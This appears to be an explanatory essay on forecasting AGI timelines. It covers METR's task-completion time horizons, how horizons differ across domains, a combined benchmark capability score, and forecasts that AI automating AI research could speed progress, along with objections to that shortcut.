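Many forecasts of AGI start from a measure developed by METR, the research group that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs, and it makes no difference how long the AI takes. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, has each model try every task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

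chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, typically about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. A model can therefore have a long horizon at 50% but a much shorter one at the reliability an employer would want.

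METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent progress has been faster than many people expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

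Individual measurements are much less precise than they look. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models' progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where the original test had just 14 tasks. METR has since added tasks, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the test is nearing the limit of what it can measure when forecasts depend on it most.

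### Horizons for different kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, took about 20 months to double.

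Those models are now old, but they are still useful for showing how much an extrapolation depends on the kind of task. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will manage a task of 10,000 minutes, about a month of full-time work:

| Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Time to reach a month-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes, as in programming | 4 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 minutes, as in computer use | 4 months | 4.1 years |
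| 2 minutes, as in computer use | 20 months, as in driving | 20.5 years |

A low starting point delays the date by about two years, and a slow doubling time delays it by another 16. For data-poor work, forecasters usually know neither the starting point nor the doubling time. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills for both jobs. If AGI has to do every job, the date depends on the last skills to be automated, which nobody may well have measured.

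The benchmarks are also a biased sample, because people build them from tasks that are easy to run and score. METR points out that reinforcement learning can readily improve performance on such tasks. The tests therefore come mainly from the data-rich end of the spectrum, where direct training works best. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks METR examined, and their results also dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of scoring it automatically. An eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new freelancer could do in a day than to what an experienced employee does.

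Tasks with plenty of data don't always improve quickly. Driving has plenty, but Tesla's software improved more slowly than anything else METR examined, perhaps because rare events matter so much on the road.

Some forecasters try to avoid depending on a single kind of task by combining many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to give each model one capability score, C. They then fitted a formula that converts the score into a time horizon in minutes:

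time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a score of 2.65, so the formula gives it a horizon of about 181 minutes, reasonably close to METR's direct measurement of 137. The best models' scores had been rising by about 0.55 a year. Extending that trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

This forecast assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues admit is an oversimplification. It also has the same problem as the general factor. If scores rise together because developers train on everything that has a benchmark, the trend can continue for years without showing much about how well models do work that has no benchmark.

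The record of past forecasts fits this worry fairly well. Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters were even further off. But they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The economic evidence is mixed, though, since superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

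Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores give only limited support to the same forecasters' dates for AGI. Epoch AI checked the forecasts of a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median predictions for 2025 scores on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. But their 2030 date also depends on how well AI performs every task without a benchmark, and nothing in 2025 could test their forecast for those tasks.

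### AI research as a shortcut

AI might be able to take on jobs with little training data before more of that data is collected. Developers could train AI on the data-rich parts of AI research, such as writing code and improving a measurable score. That AI would speed up research, which might produce systems that learn from far fewer examples. Those systems could then take on jobs like running a company. The first AI in this chain can be quite narrow, since it doesn't need to manage people or understand customers.

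Today's most aggressive forecasts take this route. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) defines two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters now expect the first milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

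The main reason for these dates is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues work out from it that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimate the date of the first milestone in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match today's speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
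| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods use the same estimate or data from the same company. METR would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The full model also did badly on its latest test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues discuss this failure but haven't settled on an explanation. The model underestimated the speed-up, so its error is little reason to expect AGI later, but it is a reason to be less confident in any date.

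Forecasts depend heavily on whether the speed-up continues to grow. Suppose that AI for data-poor jobs is ten years of research away at the historical pace. At a steady 1.7 times that pace, the research would take 5.9 years. If the pace starts at 1.7 times and doubles every six months, it would take about 19 months. Nobody can tell from a single measurement of 1.7 whether the pace is steady or growing.

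More measurements would help show whether AI progress is speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months by tracking their combined capability score. Real acceleration may be more gradual than the sudden change they simulated, which would make it harder to detect.

### Objections to the shortcut

Forecasters disagreed about this loop well before the recent acceleration. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would be more than ten times as fast within five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60%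 within thirty years. METR (2025) also describes significant disagreement over whether automating AI research would transform the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan give one reason for doubt when they argue that the parts of research that AI can't speed up may limit overall progress. METR's estimate is evidence on the other side, because it concerns the overall pace of progress at a real company, including the effect of any bottlenecks it has had so far.

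Another objection is that reaching the first milestone may not quickly lead to the second. Most of the methods in the table estimate when AI will be able to do AI research, but they provide no evidence about how soon that research would produce an AI that can do everything else. Automated researchers might focus on what they can measure, making models cheaper and raising scores on tasks with plenty of data. AI could then improve extremely fast without moving much further along Ngo's spectrum.

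Lifland and colleagues could reply that researchers can measure the ability to generalise by giving a model an unfamiliar task, limiting its practice and scoring the result, as ARC Prize does with its games. A research team of thousands of AI agents could then try many training methods and keep those whose models need the least practice. This research would have plenty of data, even though many of the jobs that require generalisation have little.

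The reply is plausible, but the score would have to be a good substitute for the actual outcome. A method that learns new games from a few hundred moves may still learn poorly from three years of a company's results, where luck matters more and nobody can start again. More AI researchers can't make a five-year outcome arrive sooner, so they would have to find a way to learn from fewer outcomes.
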